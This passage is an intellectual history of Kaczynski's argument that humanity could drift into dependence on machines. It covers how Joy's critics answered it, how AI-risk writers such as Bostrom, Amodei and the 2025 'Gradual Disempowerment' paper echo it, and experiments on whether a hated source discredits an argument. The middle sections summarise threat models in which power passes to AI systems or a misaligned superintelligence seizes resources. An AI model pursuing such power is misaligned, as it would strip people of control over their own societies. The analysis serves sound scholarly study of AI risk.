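He also pointed out that the economy of 2000 needed every worker it could find, so perhaps "some guy living in a Montana cabin" had dreamt up the idea that the masses would become superfluous. But Kaczynski's prediction applied only to a world in which machines do everything better than people, so a labor shortage in 2000 does not refute it. Kilty also mistakenly believed that Joy called his own concerns "New Luddite" thinking, probably because Joy had copied Kurzweil's heading above the quotation.

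One contributor to Slashdot, a discussion site for programmers, separated two dangers that Joy had treated as one. The first was complete dependence on machines, which he labeled "the Unabomber's fear", and the second was that superior machines would crowd people out.

### Whether anyone could stop the research

Kurzweil accepted that the dangers were real, and wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible. But he objected to Joy's remedy, and in *Promise and Peril* he distinguished three levels of relinquishment. Kaczynski would renounce all technology, Joy would give up whole fields such as nanotechnology, and Kurzweil would give up only particular dangerous designs.

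Kurzweil quoted paragraph 121 of the manifesto again to argue against Joy's version of relinquishment, first attributing it to "one observer" and then naming Kaczynski. He wrote that people might rightly resist Kaczynski as an authority, but that Kaczynski was correct that the benefits and risks of technology were entangled. Of the writers who answered Joy, only Kurzweil built on Kaczynski's ideas, and he used them to defend technological progress.

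If the parts of technology cannot be separated, as the quotation from Kaczynski claims, Kurzweil's own plan fails along with Joy's. Kurzweil could reply that a field like nanotechnology grows out of a trend toward smaller components across every industry, while engineers can decline to build a single design, such as a machine that copies itself in the open. That reply is reasonable, but it gives up the strong form of Kaczynski's claim, and the question becomes how finely people can divide technology in practice.

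Kurzweil also wrote that giving up technological advance would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". Kaczynski had written that turning off the machines "would amount to suicide". Kurzweil offered his warning as a reason to continue, but he in effect conceded most of the drift argument, because a society that cannot stop without economic ruin has already lost the choice to stop.

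More's Extropy Institute essay makes the same case more harshly. He argues that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised them cures and weapons, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though these are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. Joy's best counterexample was the American decision to give up biological weapons, but no industry had been waiting to sell them.

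Kurzweil and More both expected broad bans to drive the work underground, leaving terrorists with a monopoly on it. More concluded that open societies should speed up their own work so that they would have defenses ready. Joy relied on inspectors to prevent underground work, but he also wrote, in a sentence Dixon quotes, that ideas, unlike uranium or plutonium, "don't need to be mined and refined, and they can be freely copied", which makes the inspectors' job look nearly hopeless.

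Whether a partial ban helps depends on whether the main danger is an accident or a deliberate attack. Suppose 90 of 100 equally careful laboratories stop work on a dangerous organism. If the main danger is an accident, the ban removes nine tenths of the risk. If it is an attack, the ten that carry on may include the attackers, and the 90 that stopped may have been the ones working on a vaccine. Throughout, More assumed that the danger was an attack. Joy feared both, so he had more reason to want a ban even if some people broke it.

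Some critics objected to the control over people that stopping these technologies would require. Gregory Stock, who directed a program on medicine and technology at UCLA, wrote to Wired that only an intrusive, worldwide totalitarian regime could seriously delay them. Peter Trei, a software engineer, called the essay "manna from heaven" for people who wanted tighter control over others. Joy had admitted that verification would reduce privacy, but he did not consider that the inspectors might become something like the elite in the passage he quoted.

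Max More thought relinquishment was wrong even if it worked, because billions of people were still suffering from diseases that the new technologies might cure. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a person believes in God because belief sacrifices little and unbelief might forfeit everything. The comparison addresses the weakest part of Joy's argument, since he wrote at length about extinction and only briefly about what patients would lose. It does not settle the matter, because delaying a cure by twenty years would let a great many people die, while extinction would kill those people and prevent all later lives. The answer depends on how likely extinction is and how much a ban would reduce that likelihood, and Joy and More could only guess at both.

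Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to forgo. In the excerpts printed in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he observes that people still cannot tell, after more than 50 years, whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance. Joy could answer that he needed only a reason to think that some mistakes would be impossible to undo, and that cars, unlike the self-replicating technologies he feared, do not make more of themselves. The remark is more troubling for the drift argument, because people who cannot judge a change they have lived with for two generations are unlikely to notice in time that they are losing control.

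### Whether societies and defenses would keep up

Brown and Duguid gave the most original reply, accusing Joy of tunnel vision for projecting technology forward as though nobody would react to it. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer promised houses and cars powered by uranium. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100 because protesters, regulators and worried neighbors got in the way.

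The same thing had just happened to genetically modified food. Brown and Duguid describe StarLink, a modified corn that got into ordinary grain shipments. The company behind it had earned less than a million dollars from licensing the corn and was spending hundreds of millions on the consequences.

Brown and Duguid treated Malthus as a warning against simple projection. He expected population to double every 25 years while food supplies rose by the same fixed amount each time. Over two centuries, that would mean 256 times as many people but only nine times as much food. The world's population in fact grew about sixfold, and farmers kept pace. Belief in the projection also did harm by giving Britain a rationale for its harsh Poor Laws. They worried that exaggerated fears of technology might similarly lead to the loss of civil liberties.

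More cited the spread of nuclear weapons to show that nobody can stop a technology, while the two Xerox writers cited the stalling of nuclear power to show that society can. Both were right about their own example. Governments wanted the weapons and kept them secret, but people living near a power plant could see it and vote. Society seems able to restrain a technology when the people at risk know about the danger and have some power over whoever creates it.

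That condition makes their reply hard to apply to the drift argument. Protest slowed nuclear power and genetically modified food because people disliked them. In Kaczynski's scenario, people hand over decisions because the results are better, so there is little to protest about. Brown and Duguid themselves cite the PalmPilot, a pocket organizer that beat more complicated rivals because it was easy to use, as a technology that social forces helped. Society would promote a pleasant, reliable decision machine in the same way. Max More recommended this outright. He wanted people to absorb advances in computing as quickly and continuously as possible and build them into their organizations, so that the machines "become part of us".

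Kurzweil was reassured that computer viruses had done less than a tenth of one percent as much damage as computer networks had done good. He admitted that viruses rarely kill anyone, but thought this strengthened his case, because a deadlier threat would provoke a far more intense response. An average is the wrong measure here, because a network easily survives one successful attack, but a population attacked with an engineered plague might not. If defenses stop 999 of every 1,000 attacks, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attacks gets through is about 63 percent.

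His other safeguard was the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle. Tiny machines would have to fetch their instructions from a central server before copying themselves, so an operator could halt them all by shutting down the server. This is a sensible precaution against runaway copying, but it would not help in Kaczynski's scenario, where people could turn the machines off but depend on them too much to do so.

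Other critics thought there was no hurry. Jennifer Pournelle, an editor at a University of California research institute, told *Wired* that her health insurer needed four people to process one $50 claim. Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the common sense of a five-year-old, and that computers able to handle ordinary language were always expected soon but never arrived. They also cited a 2000 MIT conference where robotics experts rated the possibility of robots eventually displacing humans at zero on a scale from zero to five. This objection has held up poorly, since computers now hold fluent conversations. It was never a good answer to the drift argument, because people can hand one kind of decision after another to machines that have no common sense.

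Kurzweil had the same disagreement with Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who had written "One Half a Manifesto" against what he called cybernetic totalism. Lanier thought software was too brittle to turn faster hardware into intelligence. Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, answered that programmers were improving too, though he estimated that their productivity took six years to double while the price-performance of processors took one. At those rates, 30 years would make programmers 32 times as productive and improve the price-performance of processors about a billionfold. Kurzweil expected that copying the workings of the human brain would close the gap. His only comment on Joy here was a joke that it was sometimes unclear whether Joy had another half to his manifesto.

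### What Joy did next

According to Dixon, Joy spoke on the subject at least once a week in the months after the essay appeared. He held up the Pugwash conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957, as a model, and regretted that they had begun about 15 years too late. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton chose him to open a year of public lectures on information technology and the social sciences. The Los Angeles chapter of Physicians for Social Responsibility gave him an award, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences said it planned studies of the questions he had raised.

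There is less sign that Joy changed the rules for nanotechnology. His critics discussed guidelines from the Foresight Institute, founded by Eric Drexler, that asked researchers not to build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Joy can take little credit for these guidelines. Drexler had written about the dangers in the 1980s, and More complained that Joy had ignored years of the institute's work. Brown and Duguid hoped for a slower effect. They called Joy a potential "self-unfulfilling" prophet, whose warning might provoke regulators and citizens to prove him wrong. If that happened, it would be hard to tell afterward whether the danger had been small or the warning had worked.

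By 2005 Joy had left Sun and was financing new technology as a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. People answering *The disbelievers* (Termite, 2005), a question on the website MetaFilter, mentioned the move, and one recalled a recent editorial in which Joy and Kurzweil argued that nobody should publish the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Kurzweil had claimed in 2000 that he and Joy disagreed only about how narrowly to choose which parts of technology to give up. Withholding one genome is about as narrow a restriction as possible, but it still limits the pursuit of a certain kind of knowledge, as Joy had asked.

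## Whether AI risk writers took up the passage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both used Joy's essay to warn about individuals who could kill on an enormous scale. The 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment" makes the passage's argument that humanity could drift into dependence on machines, but it cites neither Kaczynski nor Joy.

A later writer could draw on Joy's fear of dangerous individuals, his proposal of relinquishment, or the drift argument, which he quoted but did not discuss. A citation of Joy is therefore evidence of his influence only on the idea for which he is cited.

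### Dangerous individuals

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy intelligent life from Earth or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He sorted these risks into four kinds. "Bangs" are sudden catastrophes. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop much further, and in a "shriek", they achieve only a narrow part of what was possible. In a "whimper", a civilization gradually loses what people value.

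Bostrom mentions Joy in a note on "bangs", his term for sudden disasters that cause extinction. He recommends a book by John Leslie, whose estimate of the risk of extinction Joy had used, and adds that the controversy over Joy's article "drew attention to some of these issues". He thanks Joy for discussions in his acknowledgments. He also cites Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in a list of works on superintelligence, meaning machines far more intelligent than people. Bostrom cites two works that reprint the Kaczynski passage, Joy's article and Kurzweil's book, but none of his 104 references is to Kaczynski or Ellul.

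Bostrom thought the most likely bang was the deliberate release of self-copying nanobots. He expected the technology to be hard to regulate because it needs no rare radioactive materials or large, conspicuous factories. Joy had written almost the same thing about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, but Bostrom credits the point to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, the book that had introduced Joy to nanotechnology. Without that reference, a reader might have concluded that Bostrom took the point from Joy.

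Joy's influence on Amodei is easier to establish, because Amodei describes it. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. On January 26, 2026, he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words on the dangers of AI (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Its section on misuse takes its title, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from Joy and quotes him at length near the beginning. In a note, Amodei recalls reading Joy's essay when it came out and says that it had "a profound impact on me".

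Amodei argues that mass killing takes both the wish and the ability, and that few people have both. Someone with the skill to create a plague has usually had a long education and has a career to lose. Suppose that in a country of 100 million people, 1,000 want to kill on a vast scale and 10,000 have the skill. If the two traits were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.1. Amodei thinks the traits tend to exclude each other, which would make the number lower still. If an AI system could supply the skill to anyone, all 1,000 would have it. Amodei admits that many of them might lack the patience for a project lasting months, but he considers this flimsy protection.

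Amodei calls Kaczynski probably the most famous exception, a capable man who did want to kill and who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. He lists him with Bruce Ivins, the government scientist he thinks was responsible for a series of attacks in 2001, and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 14 people in an attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Joy had used Kaczynski in the same way when he remarked that people were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician. Amodei's quotation from Joy comes from about two pages after the Kaczynski passage, so he had presumably read Kaczynski's argument as well. In this section of his essay, he mentions only "an anti-technological ideology", without explaining it.

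### Relinquishment

Bostrom doubted that bans would work, though he did not name Joy when he explained why. He thought nobody could prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since a little cheating does little harm, but a single breach of a ban on nanobots that copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone.

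Bostrom's alternative was differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. A government might, for example, fund vaccines and sensors while delaying work that would help someone make a biological weapon. Bostrom also wanted superintelligence early, despite its dangers, because it could help with the other risks. Joy had proposed inspectors, but Bostrom went further, arguing that if a country refused to limit dangerous nanotechnology and persuasion failed, other countries should be ready to use force.

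Bostrom's definition also conflicts with Kaczynski's program. He counts a lasting end to technological progress as an existential disaster because it would mean the permanent loss of humanity's potential. His examples include an ecological movement that takes over the world and stays in power through surveillance or mind control. By this standard, a revolution that abolished industry for good would be an existential disaster even if everyone survived it and lived contentedly. Kaczynski and Ellul questioned whether a more technological future is a better one. Bostrom's definition assumes that it can be, so anyone who adopts his vocabulary accepts a premise they questioned.

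Writers on AI risk still discussed a ban. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with abilities as broad as a person's. Some proposals would constrain the machines from outside, others would build them to be safe, and those for society ranged from ignoring the problem to banning AGI. A ban would be relinquishment in Joy's sense, but anyone who fears a technology can think of banning it, so the idea alone is poor evidence of his influence.

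Amodei praises Joy's foresight and compassion but rejects broad relinquishment as too pessimistic. In January 2026 he thought that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. He reasoned that if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He wrote that the creation of powerful AI "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". This is close to the idea of autonomous technology, and his reasoning resembles Ellul's claim that an engineer who insists on a worse method will be replaced.

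Kurzweil had already used Kaczynski's version of this idea as a reason to continue developing the technology. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing the technology is inevitable, since he sells it. But he did not hold that belief strictly. He wanted democratic governments to deny authoritarian ones the chips they needed, which he thought could delay them by a few years.

Amodei also made an exception for biological weapons. He was skeptical of most international cooperation on AI, but thought countries might agree on restraint here because even dictatorships do not want large biological attacks. He cited the existing treaties as a precedent, as Joy had. He would also require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders, a narrow control of the kind Kurzweil had preferred to Joy's broad bans.

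### How the drift argument returned

Early writing on AI risk concentrated on a different danger, a machine with the wrong goal and enough power to pursue it. Bostrom's main example of a badly programmed superintelligence is a machine that, when told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculator to do it. For further analysis he refers readers to a 2001 text on "Friendly AI" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full-time on the subject. In the drift argument the machines give good results, so making sure that each machine follows its instructions would not remove the danger.

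*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the slow process its fullest treatment. The six researchers argue that people could lose control of their civilization even if AI improves without any sudden leap and no machine seeks power. They start from a premise Kaczynski would have rejected, that today's economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. They attribute this partly to people steering these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but give more weight to the systems' dependence on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

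Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 of its revenue from taxes on wages. A policy that angered workers enough to cut wage income by a quarter would cost it $20. If AI companies later paid most of the taxes and wages brought in only $10, the same policy would cost the government $2.50. It would have much less reason to avoid the policy, even if the constitution had not changed.

Kulveit and colleagues' best historical evidence is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and tends to pay less attention to its citizens. There are exceptions. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found oil and it still taxes its citizens heavily. No one knows how quickly an established democracy would decay after losing most of its tax revenue from wages.

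The paper surveys earlier work, including Bostrom's "whimpers" and a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano thought that machine learning would make people better at getting what they can measure, which could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that evolutionary pressure would favor selfish AI systems, which might lead to human extinction.

The researchers say the closest match is a 2023 classification of risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. It describes companies that automate to work faster and prefer to trade with other automated companies, until they form a closed "production web" that needs no human workers or customers. In 2024 Critch gave a 50 percent chance that people would gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI and die out as a result, a personal estimate not based on any record of similar cases. David Krueger, one of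 the six researchers, had written a research agenda with Critch in 2020, so this line of influence is well documented.

*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique published in August 2026, treats gradual disempowerment as a new class of scenario, in contrast to the sudden takeovers that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others had described. Gradual disempowerment was new as a research topic, but Kaczynski had published the basic idea thirty years earlier. The critique also notes that the gradual accounts share the assumption that AI progress will continue without interruption. Ellul tried to explain this aspect of autonomous technology, which these accounts mostly take for granted.

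| Text | Joy | Kaczynski | Ellul | Slow loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Cited on sudden disasters and thanked for discussions | Not cited | Not cited | Yes, through evolutionary competition |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited | Yes, the whole subject |
| Amodei, 2026 | Quoted on misuse by individuals; relinquishment rejected | Named as an example of a capable killer | Not in the notes | Yes, briefly, without a source |

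Three texts are too small a sample to show that no writer on AI risk ever quoted Kaczynski's argument with approval. But they include the founding survey of existential risks and the paper that coined the term "gradual disempowerment", where acknowledging a debt to his argument would have mattered most.

### The passage and the 2025 paper compared

| Question | The Kaczynski passage | Kulveit and colleagues |
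|---|---|---|
| Why do people hand over decisions? | Machines decide better | Machines do better or cheaper work, and those who refuse them lose to those who do not |
| What part does competition play? | None | Companies and countries both compete, which keeps the process going |
| Why is it hard to reverse? | The decisions are too complex, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide | People no longer have the economic and political leverage to insist, and lost influence in one field weakens them in others |
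| Do elites keep control? | They may, in a separate scenario | They may keep their posts while the real decisions move to AI systems |
| What happens to ordinary people? | Under an elite, they die out or live like domestic animals | They may be comfortable without influence, or unable to afford necessities |
| What is the remedy? | The manifesto as a whole calls for revolution | Measurement, regulation, taxes on AI revenue and stronger democracy, with no complete plan |

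Both accounts begin with machines that outperform people. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies insisting on close human oversight would lose business to those that didn't, and that cautious countries would also fall behind. Kaczynski made competition central only in *Anti-Tech Revolution*, long after Joy had quoted him.

The two accounts differ most over why people cannot reverse the process. Kaczynski separated rule by machines from rule by an elite that no longer needs other people's work. Kulveit and colleagues combine parts of both, arguing that people lose control partly because they are no longer needed. In the benefits office example, voters who understood every decision the machine made might still fail to change the rules, because the government no longer depended on their work or taxes. Kaczynski's account of rule by machines leaves out the possibility that people could lose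 control over decisions they still understand.

Elites in the 2025 paper also fare worse than Kaczynski's. Politicians still formally make decisions, but they rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. This is closer to Ellul's politician and his experts than to Kaczynski's tiny elite. The researchers accept that a few people could end up ruling, but they complain that existing debate often concentrates on that danger and neglects the possibility that power passes to the AI systems themselves.

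Kaczynski and Kulveit and colleagues use some similar images. Kaczynski ends with human beings reduced to "the status of domestic animals", and Kulveit and colleagues compare people in a fully automated economy to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Both also imagine a population kept happy, through biological engineering in the 1995 manifesto and through drugs and virtual worlds in the 2025 paper. Kaczynski bases his objection to such a life on the power process. Kulveit and colleagues object that humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources toward its own ends, even if nobody lived worse than today, an argument that requires no theory of human needs.

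They propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and giving people AI delegates that argue for their interests. They expect rules that limit AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more reason companies have to evade it. They also worry that if only some countries hold back, the countries whose people have the least influence may end up with the strongest economies. Moen had raised a similar problem for Kaczynski's revolution. In response, the researchers call for international coordination, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

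### Where the likeness came from

Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 paper cites Bostrom's 2002 article, which cites Joy's essay, which quotes Kaczynski. But these citations did not pass on the drift argument. Bostrom cites Joy on sudden disasters, while the 2025 paper cites Bostrom on the slow erosion of values through evolution, an idea he develops from his own work and that of the economist Robin Hanson.

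In Bostrom's account, future minds that run on computers can copy themselves almost instantly, so evolution speeds up. Minds that spend some of their resources on what he calls hobbies lose to minds that spend everything on growth. A society could protect the hobbyists by taxing the others, but it would then fall behind societies that did not. He concludes that only a single authority at the highest level might be able to prevent this. Bostrom also distinguishes losing a share of total resources from losing resources absolutely, much as Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment.

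Kaczynski uses the same reasoning in his story of the rival kingdoms and their forest, but Bostrom published it fourteen years before *Anti-Tech Revolution*, so he cannot have taken it from there. The similar wording is also misleading, because Kaczynski treats hobbies as a poor substitute for a life with real goals, while Bostrom uses them to stand for the things that make a future worth having.

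Older shared ideas explain the competitive side of the argument well. Joy quoted Moravec's book on robots outcompeting people, and Bostrom cites it directly. All of these writers applied natural selection to machines or organizations, which anyone who knew some biology and economics could have done.

The idea of autonomous technology could have reached the 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues another way. They cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argued in a 2015 article on technological determinism that economic and military competition constrains what happens on a large scale, even if everyone is free to ignore it locally for a while. A scholar who surveys that debate will almost certainly have come across Ellul or Winner. Kulveit and colleagues also quote a 2024 article on competition between states, in which MacInnes and colleagues write that "what is effective becomes mandatory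 whether or not it is good for people", a claim very close to Ellul's. If Ellul's critique did reach the 2025 paper, it more likely came through academic political science than through Kaczynski and Joy.

Independent rediscovery best explains why the 2025 paper also describes people handing decisions to machines. Kaczynski had to imagine this, but by 2025 anyone could watch automated systems recommend products, trade shares and help companies choose whom to hire, and could ask what would happen if this continued. The details differ as one would expect if the writers had started from what they saw. In Kaczynski's passage, people drift into dependence on the machines, while in the 2025 paper the economy and the state drift away from what people want. The paper's argument also does not depend on the danger of turning the machines off, which is Kaczynski's most memorable point.

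The theory of competition therefore probably came from a shared stock of ideas, and several writers probably noticed the delegation of decisions to machines for themselves. Individual writers may still have taken these ideas from Joy, and the case for this is strongest with Amodei. In a section on indirect effects, he imagines people "puppeted" by AI systems that watch every move and tell them what to do and say, giving them a good life that "lacks freedom or any pride of accomplishment". These systems resemble Kaczynski's good shepherds. Amodei had read Joy's essay, which quotes the good shepherds passage, and remembered it for 25 years, but he names no source for the scenario. He may have absorbed the idea from Joy's quotation, from novels such as *Brave New World*, or from watching people use his company's products.

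Amodei also thinks people can find purpose in stories and projects they love without being the best at anything or producing economic value. Kaczynski dismissed such pursuits as surrogate activities.

### What a missing citation can show

The 2025 paper does not cite Kaczynski, Joy or Ellul, though its authors may have read them. A later researcher who learns the subject from this paper will trace its origins to Christiano, Critch and Bostrom instead.

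Reference lists show what a paper cites, but they are much weaker evidence of what its authors knew. Researchers forget where they met an idea, and they usually cite recent work in their own field. Someone who left the passage out to avoid citing a murderer would publish the same reference list as someone who had never read it.

Bostrom and Amodei are more informative because both cited Joy and so had a natural place to mention Kaczynski's argument. Embarrassment could explain why they did not discuss it there. But Amodei was willing to print Kaczynski's name, so if he was avoiding anything, it was agreement with him. Joy's emphasis on self-copying technologies and dangerous individuals explains both omissions without any stigma, since readers who mainly remembered those points would have cited him as Bostrom and Amodei did.

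Citations are becoming a weaker guide to Kaczynski's influence. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that they used Claude and ChatGPT to help with some of the writing and editing. Developers train these models on large amounts of internet text, where the manifesto has circulated since 1995, so one of Kaczynski's phrases or examples could reach a paper by people who had never read the manifesto. Nothing in the 2025 paper suggests that this happened, but its reference list would not show it if it had.

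## Experiments on whether a hated source discredits an argument

An experiment can test for stigma more directly than a study of reference lists can, because researchers randomly assign the name each reader sees on a text. If the ratings then differ by more than chance would explain, the name caused the difference.

Psychologists have tested whether a hated source discredits an argument, using political parties and national enemies as the sources. Neither is much like Kaczynski, who killed three people, so the results apply to him only by analogy.

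### Party labels

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the Yale psychologist Geoffrey Cohen reported four studies of how students judged welfare proposals he invented. The first used the answers of 72 committed liberals and conservatives. Some read about a generous plan that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added food stamps, job training and college tuition. Others read about a harsh plan that paid $250 a month, stopped after 18 months and offered none of those extras. Cohen also randomly varied whether the report said that 95 percent of House Democrats or 95 percent of House Republicans supported the plan.

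On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals gave the plan 5.46 on average when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives gave it 5.49 with Republican support and 2.69 with Democratic support. Whether the plan was generous or harsh had no direct effect on either group's ratings. Liberals rated the harsh plan 5.70 when Democrats backed it and the generous plan 3.75 when Republicans did.

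The students could tell the plans apart without party labels. Cohen showed this with 54 liberals, who each read one plan, and 28 conservatives, who read both side by side.

| Readers | Plan | No party named | Parties named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Generous | 4.75 | 3.20 (Republicans in favor) |
| Liberals | Harsh | 3.31 | 5.00 (Democrats in favor) |
| Conservatives | Generous | 3.00 | 5.00 (Republicans in favor) |
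| Conservatives | Harsh | 4.71 | 3.57 (Democrats in favor) |

Liberals who thought they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as much as other liberals did. Conservatives who saw party labels said they had read as closely as those who saw none, and they remembered about as many details, so the labels did not work by making people skip the text.

The reports in the first study and the study of 54 liberals also quoted politicians arguing for their side, so the students might have been responding to the arguments. Cohen removed the quotations in a follow-up with 29 liberals, who sealed their answers in unmarked envelopes so they wouldn't worry about looking foolish. They rated the generous plan 5.20 when they read nothing about parties and 4.07 when they learned that Democrats opposed it.

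That gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average, and dividing by it makes gaps on different scales comparable. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader from the first group would give a higher rating than one from the second about 80 percent of the time.

Cohen's results probably overstate what Kaczynski's name would do. Cohen chose students with strong political loyalties and told them what their own side thought. They may have been agreeing with their own side more than rejecting the other, and the design cannot separate the two. Readers of Kaczynski's argument would rarely have their own side's view to follow, because almost nobody belongs to a group with an official position on whether people will drift into depending on machines.

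Cohen also asked the students what had influenced them. In the first study, they rated the influence of the plan's details at 5.71 out of 7 and that of the typical Democrat's or Republican's views at 3.25. They underestimated their own party's influence on them, but readily believed that a party could sway other people, especially their political opponents. A writer's sincere claim that Kaczynski's name made no difference to him is therefore weak evidence that it didn't. The same writer might still leave the name out because he expects his readers to be less fair-minded than he is.

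### How a name changes what people read

Cohen describes an experiment that the psychologist Solomon Asch published in 1948. Asch told some students that their peers thought badly of "politicians", and they took the word to mean corrupt officials like those of Tammany Hall, the political machine that once ran New York. Students who heard that their peers admired politicians thought of statesmen like Franklin Roosevelt. The two groups disagreed partly because they were judging different things.

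In his last study Cohen found something similar. He gave 49 liberals a report on a government job training program of a kind that liberal students usually liked. Those told that Democrats opposed it were more likely than the others to assume that it offered menial work rather than good jobs and useful training. The students then wrote signed editorials that they believed would reach policy makers. Among those who had read nothing about parties, 76 percent wrote in favor of the program, and among those told that Democrats opposed it, 71 percent wrote against it.

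Some of these students read a version with scientific evidence that the program worked. They rated the arguments as equally strong whether or not Democrats opposed the program, but the evidence did not measurably reduce the effect of that opposition on their support. People can apparently recognize that an argument is good and still reject its conclusion because of who else rejects it.

The Kaczynski passage is easy to reread in this way. In it, he writes that turning the machines off would amount to suicide. A reader who thinks an engineer wrote that sentence may take it as a warning to build backup systems. A reader who knows that the author wanted industrial society to collapse may take it as a reason to act before it is too late. The second reader would be right about Kaczynski's purpose, so some of the effect of knowing the author's name comes from understanding the text better. But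 the steps of the drift argument are the same for both readers.

Cohen expected a label to have the most effect when the facts are open to interpretation and the group is relevant to the subject. Both conditions hold for Kaczynski. In 2000 nobody could check a prediction about intelligent machines, and he had killed people because of his views on technology.

Cohen was surprised that the generous plan scored 4.94 when Republicans supported it, while the harsh plan scored only 3.70 with the same support, as if readers trusted a party more when it went against its reputation. He suggested that people may believe speakers who argue against their apparent interests. If so, Joy and Kurzweil were better advocates for the passage than Kaczynski, because readers expect a man who lived in a cabin without electricity to condemn machines but don't expect it of the chief scientist of a computer company.

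### Suspicion of an enemy

In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) found that Israeli Jews rated a real peace plan, written by Israelis, lower when the researchers credited it to the Palestinians than when they credited it to the Israeli government. In a second study, Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side.

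The effect also depended on how people felt about the source. Arabs and Jewish "hawks" thought a proposal credited to a dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people, while Jewish "doves" did not. Kaczynski has admirers as well as enemies, so his name might raise some readers' ratings and lower others', and an average could hide both reactions.

Valuing a proposal less because it comes from an enemy can be sensible. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements*, a 2010 paper on Israeli attitudes, argues that people who are unsure what a proposal is worth can reasonably consider who supports it. In a negotiation, a term that pleases the other side may be bad for yours.

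This reasoning applies only partly to the drift argument. All Kaczynski stood to gain if readers believed his forecast was a justification for what he had already done, so it is fair to suspect that he chose his examples to suit his conclusion. It is also fair to doubt that a mathematician living in Montana knew how complex future decisions would become. But readers can judge the other steps without trusting him. For instance, they can check whether people do hand decisions to machines that decide well, and the murders, though strong evidence about his character, are not evidence about that.

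In newer work, Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026). Encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference. By contrast, Cohen's students followed their party even with detailed plans in front of them, although he had picked unusually partisan students. If McKay's result carries over to Kaczynski, his name should discredit the argument most among people who have only heard that the Unabomber feared computers, and less among Joy's readers, who saw 600 words of the argument before they saw the name.

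### Whether extremists hurt moderates

Kaczynski could also have discredited people who never quoted him, such as peaceful critics of technology. Sociologists call the effect of a movement's extremists on its moderates the radical flank effect. Extremists may make the whole movement look dangerous or make the moderates look reasonable by comparison.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments, with 1,116 people on animal rights and 1,656 on climate change. Everyone read about two invented groups, first one whose tactics and demands varied, then a moderate one that stayed the same. In the animal rights experiment, the first group's members either held peaceful marches, or blocked traffic and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. They wanted either better conditions on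 factory farms or an end to eating animals.

Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the second. Both gains are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. Someone who had read about radical tactics would rate the moderates higher than someone who had not about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The effect did not vary with political party, and the radicalism of the first group's demands made no difference to support for the moderates.

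In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the radical group by about half a standard deviation, and radical demands lowered it by about 1.1 standard deviations. People's wider views, such as whether they meant to eat less meat, did not change.

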